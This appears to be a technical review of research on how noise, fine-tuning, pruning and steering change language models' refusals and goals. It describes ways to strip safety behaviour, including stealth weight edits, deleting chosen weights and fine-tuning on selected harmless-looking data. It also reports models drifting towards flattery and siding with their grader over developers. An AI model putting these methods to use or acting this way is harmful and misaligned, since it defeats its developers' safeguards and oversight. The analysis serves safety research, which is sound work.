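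Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, looked instead at errors on noisy pictures. If the boundary is flat and noise of size σ per pixel value causes errors at a rate μ, the nearest error lies at distance zσ, where a share μ of a bell curve's area lies more than z standard deviations above the mean. In their example, pictures have 3,072 pixel values and σ is 0.1, so a noisy picture typically lies about 5.54 from the original. An error rate of 1 percent makes z equal to 2.33 and puts the nearest error 0.23 from the original, about 24 times closer than the noisy picture. At an error rate of one in a million, the distance would still be only 0.48.

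Real networks came close to this prediction. One network misread 0.1 percent of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. The noise had a length of about 31. The formula predicted that the nearest such error would be 0.246 from the clean photograph, and a search found one at 0.189. Training against chosen changes also reduced errors in noise, and training on noise gave some protection against chosen changes. One digit classifier was an exception. It became more robust to small chosen changes without improving in noise, because its boundary was not close to flat. Ford and colleagues also give a bound that doesn't require a flat boundary, but it applies to the distance from a typical noisy picture to an error, not from the clean picture.

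A tester can therefore learn about chosen changes from random ones, but only if the random ones are long enough. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, tried shorter noise on networks that separate pairs of classes of small colour pictures. Their attack could flip the network's answer on about 90 percent of the test pictures. They gave each of these pictures 2,000 random changes. When the changes were up to five times as long as the attack, at least one of the 2,000 flipped the answer for only 2.6 percent of the pictures. This rose to 41 percent with changes up to ten times as long.

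The 41 percent is surprisingly high. If the boundary were flat and as far away as the attack suggests, a random change ten times as long would succeed about once in 70 million tries. The attack probably overestimated the distance, since it searched along just one direction, computed from a single gradient. An overestimate by a factor of 1.6 would explain the result.

Sutton and colleagues also describe a case in which high dimension doesn't protect against noise. If there is no gap between two classes, a typical input's distance from the boundary shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. The component of random noise towards the boundary shrinks at the same rate, so the share of inputs that noise flips stays steady as the dimension grows. A goal that is only just acceptable could be equally exposed to noise.

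### How far inevitability has been proved

In *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin compare the assumptions behind twelve theoretical studies of adversarial examples. Six cover any classifier but assume something about how the data are distributed. Two allow any data but treat the classifier as linear. None covers every classifier on every kind of data. One study describes a task on which every accurate network of a certain size is fragile, although a larger network can be both accurate and stable. Bastounis et al. conclude that theory offers a plausible explanation of the failures seen in practice, but that a gap remains between the proofs and real systems.

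These theorems are hard to apply to goals. The ones that hold for any classifier describe how close a typical input is to an error, and they require a known distribution of inputs. Applying them to goals would require knowing how likely training is to produce each possible goal, which nobody knows.

The survey also covers changes to weights, which are closer to changes in goals. One study shows that a robust network and a fragile one can have nearly identical weights and both be perfectly accurate. Other studies describe "stealth attacks", in which an attacker alters a few weights so that the network gives a wrong answer on one chosen input but performs as before on a large test set. Bastounis and colleagues report that, under reasonable assumptions, an attacker can compute such a change with high probability.

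More than a decade of work has not made classifiers as robust as human vision. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) suggest a reason. For small pictures with 3,072 pixel values, they found that the inputs a standard network confidently labels "cat" vary along about 3,060 dimensions, while natural pictures of a class vary along about 20. A set that fills so much of the space has members close to any picture. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets were more robust, though this correlation doesn't establish that lowering the dimension would make a network more robust. They call adversarial examples a "prototypical warmup problem of misalignment", but they measured perception, not goals.

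### Who picks the error

In attacks on classifiers, someone deliberately picks the harmful change, usually by computing which direction most increases the network's loss. The attacker can also make a new change for every picture, while an error in a goal is a single change that affects all of a system's decisions. This difference offers less protection than it might seem to. Sutton and colleagues proved that, in a simple model with a flat boundary between classes, a change that pushes one input well past the boundary will very probably also flip the label of another input of the same class.

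The more serious difference is that a goal error may arise without anyone designing it. A tired rater who marks the wrong answer has not worked out which mistake would do the most harm, as a stealth attacker may have. Applying the worst-case figures to goals therefore requires separate evidence that some process selects goal errors for their harm, or pushes towards harmful ones for other reasons.

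## Random and chosen changes to the insides of language models

Researchers can change a language model's weights or activations directly to see how its behaviour changes. Small random changes to the weights usually leave a model's refusals of harmful requests in place, while small changes chosen deliberately or produced by training on harmful data can remove them. But among a few hundred random changes to a large model, some raise its score on a given task, which is hard to explain if only a few directions in the weights matter for that task.

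### How much noise a refusal survives

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, tested four open chat models with seven or eight billion weights each: Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna. They drew a random direction in weight space and scaled its part in each layer to the length of that layer's weights. A step of 0.1 along this direction changes every layer by 10 percent of its length, a relative size ε of 0.1. After each step, they gave the altered model 80 harmful requests and searched its answers for stock refusal phrases.

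All four models kept refusing as before while their weights stayed close to the original values. Beyond a certain distance, refusals collapsed almost at once, so a plot of the results looks like a basin with steep walls. Scores on knowledge questions in maths, history and policy instead peaked near the original weights and declined gradually.

The floor of the basin may look flat partly because of how Peng and colleagues measured it. They made each model always pick its most likely next word, so a refusal looks the same until another opening becomes more likely. Noise could therefore greatly weaken the tendency to refuse before any answer changed. A crude phrase search can also count nonsense as compliance, but Peng and colleagues report that the altered models still wrote fluently where they had stopped refusing.

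The models broke down completely once the noise was more than half as long as the weights. By the earlier formula, noise half as long as the weights leaves a cosine of 0.894 between the old weights and the new. So a high cosine between two sets of weights doesn't guarantee similar behaviour, and it can't be used as a measure of the alignment between two goals.

Different random directions gave similar results. Peng and colleagues averaged over eight directions for Llama 2 and found that three were nearly enough. This similarity suggests that noise weakens refusals through many small effects at once. If a single direction in the weights determined whether the model refused, some random directions would have done several times as much damage as others, as happened with single random directions in classifiers.

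Small random changes to a chat model's weights can even protect it from some attacks that use prompts tuned against one exact set of weights. Peng and colleagues tried six such prompts on Llama 2, and four worked. Far fewer worked on some slightly altered copies of the model, because the attacker had fitted the prompts so closely to the original weights that a small random change could stop them from working. This is a weak defence, since an attacker can tune a prompt against several altered copies at once.

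### How fine-tuning leaves the basin

Changes made by training quickly led the same models to comply with harmful requests. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 and Vicuna on a small number of harmful examples, and compliance with the 80 requests rose from at most 5 percent to at least 90 percent. When the researchers mixed in an equal number of safe examples, compliance stayed below 2 percent. On the map of the basin, the harmful run left the basin, while the mixed run stayed inside.

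That map had to use the line from the starting weights to the finished ones as an axis. Fine-tuning moves the weights in very few dimensions, and a random direction is almost perpendicular to all of them, so a map with random axes hardly shows the movement. Testing random directions can therefore miss the direction that training will take.

Peng and colleagues nevertheless proposed using noise to predict how well a model will withstand fine-tuning. Their score is the average share of requests that randomly altered copies still refuse, leaving out copies that refuse nothing. Llama 2 scored 85 and Vicuna 73. Llama 2 also held up slightly better after fine-tuning on the smallest amount of harmful data, complying with 90 percent of the requests, compared with 95 percent for Vicuna. A difference of five percentage points between two models is weak evidence that the score predicts how well a model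 withstands fine-tuning.

The score does pick up damage that an ordinary test understates. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, computed it from 100 random directions for newer models. The original Qwen-2.5-7B scored 78.5 and complied with 2.1 percent of harmful requests. They then fine-tuned it on 3,000 harmless examples, picked in three different ways:

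| Examples used for fine-tuning | Score under noise | Compliance without noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5 | 2.1 percent |
| Those calling for medium-sized changes to the weights | 65.5 | 5.8 percent |
| Picked at random | 57.0 | 12.7 percent |
| Those calling for the largest changes | 48.8 | 18.4 percent |

In the second row, the model's score under noise has dropped by 13 points, so a smaller further change could make its refusals fail. A tester might conclude that little had happened, because the model still refuses about 94 percent of harmful requests without noise. Llama 3.1 showed the same ordering. Harmless data can lower the score under noise because the updates it produces are not random.

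### Which directions are dangerous

If noise is harmless over some distance and fine-tuning is not, the basin must be much narrower in some directions than in others. In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the narrow directions. They defined the alignment direction as the weights of an aligned model minus those of its base model, which has had no safety training. The model's refusals survived large moves along this direction but quickly disappeared when its weights moved in the direction of harmful fine-tuning. The harmful updates were almost exactly perpendicular to the alignment direction, with an average cosine of 0.0006, and Yang and colleagues concluded that the dangerous directions are those perpendicular to it.

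That conclusion is too broad. Nearly every direction in such a large space is almost perpendicular to the alignment direction. The random directions that Yang and colleagues drew for comparison had an average cosine of 0.0085 with it, so more than 99.99 percent of their squared length was perpendicular. If perpendicular directions were generally dangerous, the random changes in Peng and colleagues' tests would have destroyed refusals immediately. Both results can hold if a small minority of perpendicular directions are dangerous and harmful fine-tuning moves the model along them.

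Yang and colleagues report a cosine with the alignment direction of 0.0006 for harmful updates and 0.0085 for random directions, and they treat the gap as a sign that harmful updates are unusually perpendicular to it. But in a space of seven billion dimensions, a uniformly random direction should have a cosine of around 0.00001, about 700 times smaller than the random value they report. Their random values also barely change from one row of the table to the next, although true random cosines would scatter around zero. Perhaps the researchers averaged absolute values over many smaller blocks of weights. Whatever the reason, the comparison can't show that harmful updates are closer to perpendicular than they would be by chance. Bach and colleagues had the same difficulty with tiny cosines, so they compared directions only over the 1,000 weights that alignment training had changed most.

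Yang and colleagues built a defence that penalizes the part of each update that is perpendicular to the alignment direction. When they fine-tuned Llama 2 without the penalty on data that was up to 20 percent harmful, an average of 21.5 percent of its answers to new malicious instructions were unsafe. With the penalty, this fell to 4.1 percent, and accuracy on the intended task stayed at about 83 to 84 percent. The defence worked in these tests, but perhaps not for the reason they gave. If most of a typical update is perpendicular to the alignment direction, penalizing that part also limits how far fine-tuning moves the model in any direction.

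Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, dispute the idea behind such defences that safety occupies its own directions. They used five Llama and Qwen models with between one and seven billion weights. Like Yang and colleagues, they took the difference between aligned and base weights, then split it into perpendicular directions ranked by how much each contributes to the difference. They fine-tuned the aligned models on maths problems or on harmful answers, and kept only the part of the update that lay in the top-ranked directions. As a control, they instead kept the part in a random subspace of the same size.

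The top directions held no more of the update's squared length than random ones did, whether the update came from maths or from harmful data, but the part they held had more effect. In one run, Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights on maths problems mixed with 20 percent harmful data. Keeping the top half of the directions gave 55 percent accuracy in maths and a harmfulness rating of 1.80 on a scale from 1 to 5. Keeping a random subspace of the same size gave 52 percent and 1.68. The top directions amplified whatever the model was learning, good or bad, so their sensitivity isn't specific to safety.

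Ponkshe and colleagues then looked for a safety subspace elsewhere. If one exists, alignment training and harmful fine-tuning should both act on it, in opposite ways, and their updates should overlap more with each other than either does with an update from training on maths. Every pair overlapped more than chance would predict, but the largest overlap was between the maths update and the harmful one. The results for activations were similar. Activations from two sets of harmful prompts sometimes had less in common with each other than with activations from a set of maths problems.

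The two papers disagree most directly over whether a defence can use the alignment difference to block harm without blocking useful learning. Yang and colleagues report that it can, but when Ponkshe and colleagues removed the top directions from an update, harmfulness and maths ability fell together. It may matter that Yang and colleagues applied the penalty throughout training, which gave the model a chance to learn its task another way, while Ponkshe and colleagues cut pieces out of a finished update. The two groups also use "moving along the alignment difference" in different senses. Yang and colleagues moved along one line, while Ponkshe and colleagues used a subspace built from many of the difference's component directions. That subspace contains a vast number of other lines, some of which can be harmful.

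### Removing a chosen 3 percent of the weights

A third kind of experiment deletes weights instead of shifting them. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, searched Llama 2 chat models for weights that matter for refusing requests but matter little for anything else. Setting such weights to zero, fewer than 3 percent of the total, raised compliance with harmful requests from zero to more than 90 percent. Average accuracy on six ordinary language tasks was 58 percent before the deletion and stayed above 50 percent after it.

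Wei and colleagues' closest comparison for this result comes from a separate experiment, in which they deleted weights at random. They did not compare it with deleting a random 3 percent, although people often quote the result as if they had. Once they had deleted 10 percent at random, accuracy was below 50 percent and refusals were noticeably less reliable. Deleting chosen weights therefore broke refusals with a smaller change and did less damage to everything else. Deleting the weights that mattered least for refusals instead made the smaller of the two models slightly safer.

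Even the chosen deletion is not a tiny change. If the deleted weights are of average size, removing 3 percent of the model's weights is a perturbation with a relative size of √0.03, or about 0.17, and removing 10 percent gives about 0.32.

This result seems to contradict Ponkshe and colleagues, because it separates refusing from general ability fairly well. But Wei and colleagues also found that the two were entangled. When they deleted the weights that mattered most for refusals, without sparing those that other tasks needed, accuracy dropped to about 35 percent. To test whether a model could lose its refusals only through changes to the weights they had found, they froze up to 48 percent of the weights, starting with those most important for safety, and fine-tuned the rest on 50 harmless examples. Compliance still rose to 91 percent, as it did with nothing frozen. A small set of weights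 can therefore be necessary for refusals even though fine-tuning can remove the refusals without changing those weights.

These experiments covered only the Llama 2 family, but *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) cites several studies in which safety was seriously damaged by deleting 1 to 5 percent of neurons, the units that the weights connect. It proposes a training method that repeatedly removes the neurons most critical for safety and retrains the model to refuse without them, so that refusal depends on more of the network. If the method works as intended, refusals are concentrated in a few places partly because of how developers train models, and developers could reduce that concentration.

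### Random changes that make a model better

The idea that a few directions matter and noise misses them fits the experiments so far, but it is harder to reconcile with Gan and Isola's search for improved models among random changes. If performance on a task depended on one fixed direction in a model with a billion weights, then by the earlier formula the best of 300 random changes of length ε would move the model only about 0.0001ε in that direction, compared with ε for an aimed change. But *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* repeated the search with 300 tries and found improved versions of most of the models it tested on school maths.

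On some tasks, Gan and Isola found that most of the random changes raised accuracy. This can happen if the original weights are at a low point for that task, so that moving in nearly any direction raises the score. If accuracy only sloped in a single direction, half of all random changes would lower it. Gan and Isola point out that this result is compatible with good pretraining, the initial training on vast amounts of text. Pretraining finds weights that are best on average over many tasks, which may not be the best for any one of them.

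Gan and Isola reproduced the effect in a toy network that predicts the next point on a curve. They trained it on several families of curves, including straight lines, waves and sawtooths, then made 1,000 randomly altered copies and used each to continue a straight line. The continuations took various shapes from the training data, and some fitted the line closely. The changes did almost nothing to an untrained network, and a network trained only on lines had no room to improve. This suggests that noise in a broadly trained model can switch it between behaviours it has already learned. Gan and Isola suggest that these behaviours might include different personalities as well as skills, which would make the effect more relevant to goals, but they didn't test this.

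The total length of the noise explains part of the puzzle. Gan and Isola added noise of 0.005 per weight, which in a billion dimensions has a total length of about 158. A ten-thousandth of that is about 0.016, more than three times the change to a typical weight. If performance rises steeply in some direction, a shift of that length could be enough to improve it noticeably. In that case, the two kinds of evidence conflict less than they seem to, because noise that looks small per weight may be very long in total.

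The higher scores also overstate how much new ability the models gained. Gan and Isola broke down the improvement of a Qwen model with three billion weights on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. About 19 percentage points came from problems that the original model had answered correctly but in a format that the marking program rejected. Only about 12 points came from problems it had got wrong.

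In an October 2026 paper, Dufour and colleagues obtained similar gains by adding noise only to the model's output scores. They also tested how much of the network the noise has to reach. On the Countdown puzzle, changing any single block of layers recovered much of the gain, and changing just one component inside the first block recovered at least 85 percent of it, so most of the improvement can't come from coordinated adjustments across billions of weights.

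One of their comparisons bears closely on whether the good changes share a direction. If the 50 best random changes all leaned towards better weights, then averaging them into one model would keep the shared lean and cancel most of the noise. Dufour and colleagues included such an average in their results for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, here as percentages of correct answers:

| Method | Countdown | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
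|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.6 | 63.3 | 87.5 |
| Selected weight changes, averaged into one model | 68.4 | 62.0 | 87.6 |
| Selected weight changes, voting | 91.7 | 80.7 | 89.8 |
| Original model, voting over varied answers | 92.1 | 77.7 | 89.4 |
| Selected changes to output scores, voting | 90.7 | 81.3 | 91.9 |

The averaged model is hardly better than the original, and it is slightly worse on the harder maths problems of MATH-500. Any direction the selected changes shared was too weak to help much, as the best-of-N formula predicts. The large gains appear only when the altered models' answers are combined by a vote.

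Dufour and colleagues explain this by how small weight changes affect the output. They predicted each altered model's output scores with a linear approximation and checked whether it reproduced the changes in the model's choice of next token. It reproduced about 90 percent of those changes at 0.001 per weight, the noise level they used, but only 47 percent at 0.004 and 25 percent at 0.006. Gan and Isola measured how common improvements are at 0.005, where the linear account may leave out much of what happens. Dufour and colleagues also stopped at models with seven billion weights, while Gan and Isola found improvements to be most common in a model with 32 billion. The voting results for smaller models are convincing, but what surrounds the weights of the largest models is still an open question.

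*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, published in November 2026, offers an explanation that allows for real structure near the weights. The researchers taught 18 models new tasks by training one fixed vector per layer and adding it to the activations for every input. Average accuracy over 17 tasks rose from 62.0 to 74.6 percent, matching a standard fine-tuning method that adjusts over 200 times as many numbers. On this account, the pretrained model already has the skill and needs only a shift in its activations to use it. Random search does better where the region of improvement is wide because many different changes will then work.

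This would also make the success of random search less surprising. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, the fixed vectors contain about 40,000 numbers. If random weight changes acted like random pushes in that smaller space, the best of 300 changes would move the model by about 0.017ε in a chosen direction, more than 100 times as far as in a space of a billion dimensions. No one has shown that they do act this way, but the estimated distance depends heavily on which dimensions one counts.

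### Learned and random directions in the activations

The contrast between learned and random directions is much clearer for activations. A model's activations at one layer often have a few thousand dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a component of 1/64 along any learned direction, such as one for altruism. A random change would therefore typically have to be 64 times as long as a change along the learned direction to push the model equally hard towards that trait.

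Experiments support this. In a table in *Genesis Steering* (2026), the learned directions produced the target behaviour in 87 to 98 percent of cases at the highest strength, and a random direction did so in 1 percent. At the next lower strength, the learned directions produced it in 66 to 80 percent of cases and the random one in none. *Angular Steering* (2025) changes behaviour by rotating activations within a plane. When two random directions defined the plane, the rotation had little or no effect in five of six models. This comparison is less fair than it looks, because rotation changes only the part of the activation that lies in the plane, and a random plane contains very little of it.

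For learned vectors too, length matters less than direction. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no correlation between how far apart the examples with and without a trait were in activation space and how well the resulting vector steered the model.

*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* measured how much error trained vectors can tolerate by rotating them away from their original direction while keeping their length fixed. The vectors kept at least 90 percent of their effect up to a rotation of 34 degrees, equivalent to adding perpendicular noise about two-thirds as long as the vector. A vector rotated towards the vector for another trait kept 90 percent only up to 13 degrees, equivalent to a perpendicular change less than a quarter as long as the vector. The first test covered nine behaviours and the second covered four, so the figures are not exactly comparable. Still,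 an error towards another behaviour appears to weaken a vector's effect far more than an error of the same size in other directions.

This can happen without anyone intending harm. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) tested six models steered towards traits unrelated to refusal. Depending on the trait, the success rate of simple attacks rose by up to 57 percent or fell by up to 50 percent. The size of the effect correlated with the overlap between the trait's direction and the refusal direction. The people who built these vectors wanted a certain personality, and the vectors happened to point partly towards or away from refusal. This is a directed pressure in the terms used earlier, and neither the random nor the worst-case figures describe it.

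A direction can also be sensitive without being useful for producing a particular outcome. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) looked for the directions in activation space with the highest curvature. Pushing a model along them disrupted its behaviour but did not steer it coherently, and in one Llama model a push that might have been expected to weaken refusals made it refuse everything. These directions accounted for only 1 to 5 percent of the squared length of ordinary steering vectors. An adversary who wants to wreck a model would therefore choose different changes from one who wants to redirect it, so which change is worst depends on the harm being considered.

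### Refusals and test scores are not goals

All these experiments measure what a model does on a set of prompts, and a score can change while the goal stays the same. The format errors in the GSM8K results are an example, since the original model had already solved those problems. A model might also stop refusing because noise has damaged its ability to recognize a harmful request, even if its goal is unchanged. Tests can also overcount refusals. The base version of Llama 2, which has had no safety training, sometimes repeated the safety instructions in its prompt, and the phrase search used by Peng and colleagues counted this as refusing.

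Some activation experiments use labels that sound closer to goals. *What Can We Actually Steer?* reports that deception and power seeking were among the easiest behaviours to amplify, and warns that attackers could exploit this. But the trait scores measure how strongly the model's responses show a trait while the vector is switched on. To test goals, researchers would need to put an altered model in many different situations and check whether its choices still favour the same outcomes, including when those outcomes require unfamiliar actions. None of these studies did that, so the safe distance they found for refusals can't be assumed to hold for goals.

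## Whether training pushes goals at random

Whether the figures for random or worst-case changes apply to a real system depends on how training changes that system. Training updates might affect alignment at random, apply directed pressure that is not aimed for or against alignment, or be chosen by an adversary. Most of the evidence points to directed pressure, but it comes from studies of behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests or pleasing a grader, and not of goals themselves.

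### Telling noise, directed pressure and an adversary apart

If 100 of 10,000 directions are sensitive, random noise will have only about 1 percent of its squared length in them, so an update with 20 percent in those directions is almost certainly not noise.

Noise also accumulates more slowly than a steady push. Over T equal steps, the total change grows in proportion to √T for noise and T for a steady push. Between steps 1,000 and 4,000, the total change in a model's weights since the start of training should therefore double if the steps were noise and quadruple if they all pointed the same way. This comparison needs to be corrected for step size, which developers usually reduce as training goes on.

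Neither measurement can distinguish directed pressure from an adversary, because the changes from both would overlap with sensitive directions and grow steadily. To tell them apart, a researcher needs to compare the damage with that from an equally long and steady push that nobody chose with safety in mind, for example by training copies of the model on randomly picked harmless data. If the run in question does no more damage than training does to those copies, there is no reason to suspect an adversary.

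Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, looks steady by the growth test. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the largest component of the weight change accounts for over 99 percent of the gains in reasoning and evolves linearly through training. The researchers could therefore predict the final update from a short early stretch, which would not be possible with a random walk. Doing so sped up training by as much as 2.5 times while keeping more than 96 percent of the performance. The version that Yuchen et al. (2026) published covers 13 models and 10 training algorithms. However, the result concerns reasoning ability, and a goal could still drift at random in the small remainder of the update.

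Supervised fine-tuning on a narrow subject also pushes a model in a particular direction. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that it creates strong biases in the model's activations, from which simple tools can recover the subject of the training data.

### What noise would do to a model's refusals

In the null model of Springer and colleagues, which treats fine-tuning updates as noise, a random update costs an aligned skill such as refusal an average loss of

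η²Tr(F) / (2n).

Here n is the number of weights and η is the length of the update. F is the Fisher information matrix, an n-by-n table that records how strongly small changes to the weights alter the probabilities the model gives to its responses. Its trace, Tr(F), is the sum of its diagonal entries, which equals the sum of the curvatures in all n perpendicular directions. Dividing the trace by n gives the average curvature, so this is the earlier formula for random changes, written with different symbols.

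Suppose a model has a billion weights and 100 sensitive directions, each with a curvature of 10, and no curvature in any other direction. The trace is 1,000, and a random update of length 1 raises the loss by 0.0000005. An update of the same length that lies entirely in the sensitive directions raises the loss by 5, which is ten million times as much. That increase makes the desired responses roughly 150 times less likely.

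Real updates probably fall somewhere between random and worst-case changes. If 1 percent of an update's length lies in the sensitive directions, it makes an angle of 89.4 degrees with them, which most people would call perpendicular. Yet it raises the loss by 0.0005, a thousand times as much as a random update does. One hundred such updates in the same direction raise the loss by 5, compared with 0.00005 for 100 independent random updates.

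The noise model fits the finding that small random changes to a chat model's weights leave it about as safe as before, but it doesn't fit fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues cite earlier work in which fewer than 100 training steps on ordinary instruction data sharply reduced refusals, with much of the drop in the first five steps.

### How a harmless start can bend into harm

If an update overlaps with the sensitive directions from the outset, a steady push explains the damage. The harder case is a run that starts out harmless. Springer and colleagues show how it could still go wrong if three conditions hold, which they call the Alignment Instability Condition:

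- Nearly all the curvature of the aligned skill lies in a few directions, and it is at least λ in each of them.
- The first fine-tuning step has almost no component in those directions.
- As the model moves, the slope of the fine-tuning loss changes in a way that turns the path towards those directions. The number γ measures how strongly.

The turning is easiest to follow with two directions. Let x be the distance moved along a harmless direction and y the distance along a sensitive one with a curvature of 10. Suppose the fine-tuning loss is −x + 0.1xy. At the start, this loss slopes only along x, so the first step does no harm. But its slope along y is 0.1x, which becomes nonzero once the model moves. After a training time t, the model has moved about t along x and about 0.05t² along y, in the negative direction. At t = 1, the distance along y is 0.05 and the aligned skill has lost 0.0125.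 At t = 2, the distance is 0.2 and the skill has lost 0.2, sixteen times as much.

Springer and colleagues derive a general lower bound on the damage, proportional to λγ²t⁴, for the early part of training. The fourth power arises because distance grows with t² and the damage grows with the square of the distance. This growth would make a smooth process look sudden, since only 6 percent of the damage would have occurred halfway through.

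| Movement in the sensitive directions | Distance after T steps | Loss after T steps | Effect of doubling T on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent random steps | √T | T | 2 times |
| A steady push | T | T² | 4 times |
| A path that bends towards them | T² | T⁴ | 16 times |

The bound needs one more assumption than the paper states. Its theorem about the loss has an error term of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small. This matters because the region of safe weights may also bend. In the example, suppose the safe weights lie along the curve y = −0.05x² rather than the straight line y = 0. All three conditions still hold at the starting point, but the path now bends with the safe region, and the loss at t = 2 is about 0.00002 instead of 0.2. Springer and colleagues write that rotation of the sensitive directions brings only constant factors and lower-order corrections, but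 here it removes almost all the damage. Their theory therefore explains how a harmless start can lead to harm, but it doesn't establish their claim that harm is "structurally inevitable".

### Seven datasets and an overlap score

To test the theory, Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, on seven datasets. They changed either all the weights or only a low-rank adapter, a compact add-on that restricts the update to few directions. A third model then rated the answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5:

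| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, all weights | Llama, all weights | Qwen, adapter | Llama, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Summaries of chats | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| 100 random instructions (Alpaca) | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| 100 random school maths problems | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| 100 selected instructions (Alpaca) | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
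| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

The two Alpaca rows come close to a test of what an adversary could do. Both use 100 harmless-looking examples from the same collection, but the researchers picked one set at random and the other by gradient matching, which finds examples that change the weights in a similar way to harmful data. When they trained all of Llama's weights, the random examples raised the harmfulness rating by 0.65 and the selected ones raised it by 2.59, about four times as much. The difference was smaller for Qwen and disappeared for Llama with an adapter. The selected examples may also resemble one another more, and so push the weights in a more consistent direction, but the researchers did not measure this.

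Training can push a model strongly in one direction even without such selection. Random maths problems made Qwen almost as harmful as the selected instructions did, though they hardly affected Llama. Whether the data is harmless is evidently a poor guide to which way it will push a model.

Springer and colleagues also computed an overlap score, which uses the curvature formula to estimate the damage by multiplying the Fisher matrix on both sides by the finished weight change. When they trained all the weights, the score was clearly higher for the financial, medical and openly harmful data than for the harmless data. It did not identify the selected Alpaca examples as harmful, though it should have been most useful there because those examples look harmless but aren't. With adapters, the score did not clearly track harmfulness. The researchers suspect that adapters introduce new dominant directions,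 which would make a Fisher matrix from the original model a poor guide.

The score rises with the square of an update's length, so it doesn't provide the comparison with chance that the noise hypothesis calls for. A long update with no special direction can score higher than a short one aimed at the sensitive directions. Dividing the score by the update's squared length and by the average curvature would remove this effect. Springer and colleagues present the score as a way to assess risk in advance, but developers can't calculate it before training because it requires the finished weight change.

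Their evidence that the curvature is confined to few directions has a similar weakness. They estimated it from 100 safe answers in a space compressed to 4,096 dimensions. If each answer contributes one gradient, no more than 100 of the 4,096 curvatures can differ from zero, whatever the model is like. The rapid fall-off among the largest curvatures is better evidence. They did not measure curvature coupling, the new part of the theory, because it takes too much computation for models of this size. They also did not track the loss over time to look for a fourth power. The experiments support directed pressure in general but not this particular account of it.

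### Traits that spread because they accompany reward

Reinforcement learning can spread a trait that nobody rewards. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derive how fast this happens. Each training step multiplies the probability of each possible response by its own factor. The change in the average level of a trait is the covariance between that factor and the trait, which measures how much the two vary together. This is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes a population.

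Suppose half of a model's answers are flattering, and 60 percent of the flattering answers are correct, compared with 40 percent of the others. A training step raises the probability of each correct answer by 10 percent and lowers the probability of each incorrect one by 10 percent. The share of flattering answers then rises from 50 to 51 percent, although the reward depends only on correctness. Further steps keep raising the share as long as flattering answers are correct more often than the others. If they were correct less often, the share would fall.

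Soubki and colleagues tried this on a language model with half a billion weights. They trained it on four-option arithmetic questions, each with a hint from a user, and rewarded only correct answers. The share of hints that were right varied between runs, from 10 to 90 percent. After 100 updates, models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. A hint that is right half the time is more accurate than a random guess among four options, so following it earned more reward during training.

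The equation closely tracked the measured change. This was expected, because the equation is an identity that must hold once the change in each response's probability is known, and the researchers obtained those changes by comparing the model before and after each step. The experiment does show that the pressure is real and has a consistent direction, which depends on what happens to accompany reward in the training data.

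The same reasoning suggests that the traits that spread furthest should be those that successive training steps have in common. Suppose training consists of 1,000 steps divided equally among 100 environments, which are separate sets of tasks with their own scoring. A habit that raises the score in only one environment receives 10 pushes, while a strategy that raises it in all of them receives 1,000. If the pushes towards the separate habits are perpendicular to each other, they combine to a length of 100, a tenth of the length of the shared push.

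One such strategy is to work out what the grader wants. A toy model in *Physics of RL* gives a scaling law for this strategy, in which enough variety in training can make reward-seeking reasoning dominant, however unlikely it is at first. If real training behaves the same way, this is awkward for developers, because varied training is also a standard remedy for a model that has learned to rely on the wrong feature. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, proposes a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The aim is to test, by measurement, the mostly qualitative arguments made so far about which traits spread.

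### Models that side with their grader

A model that seeks its grader's approval behaves the same as one that pursues its developers' goals, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell the two apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, that described the grader as preferring one style of code and the developers as preferring another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If both copies write code in the style the grader supposedly prefers, the model is seeking reward. They first checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and on short coding tasks it identified the right party each time.

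They then applied it to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users and developers. The results changed comparatively little over the run when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and developers, whereas a general rise in suggestibility would have affected every pair.

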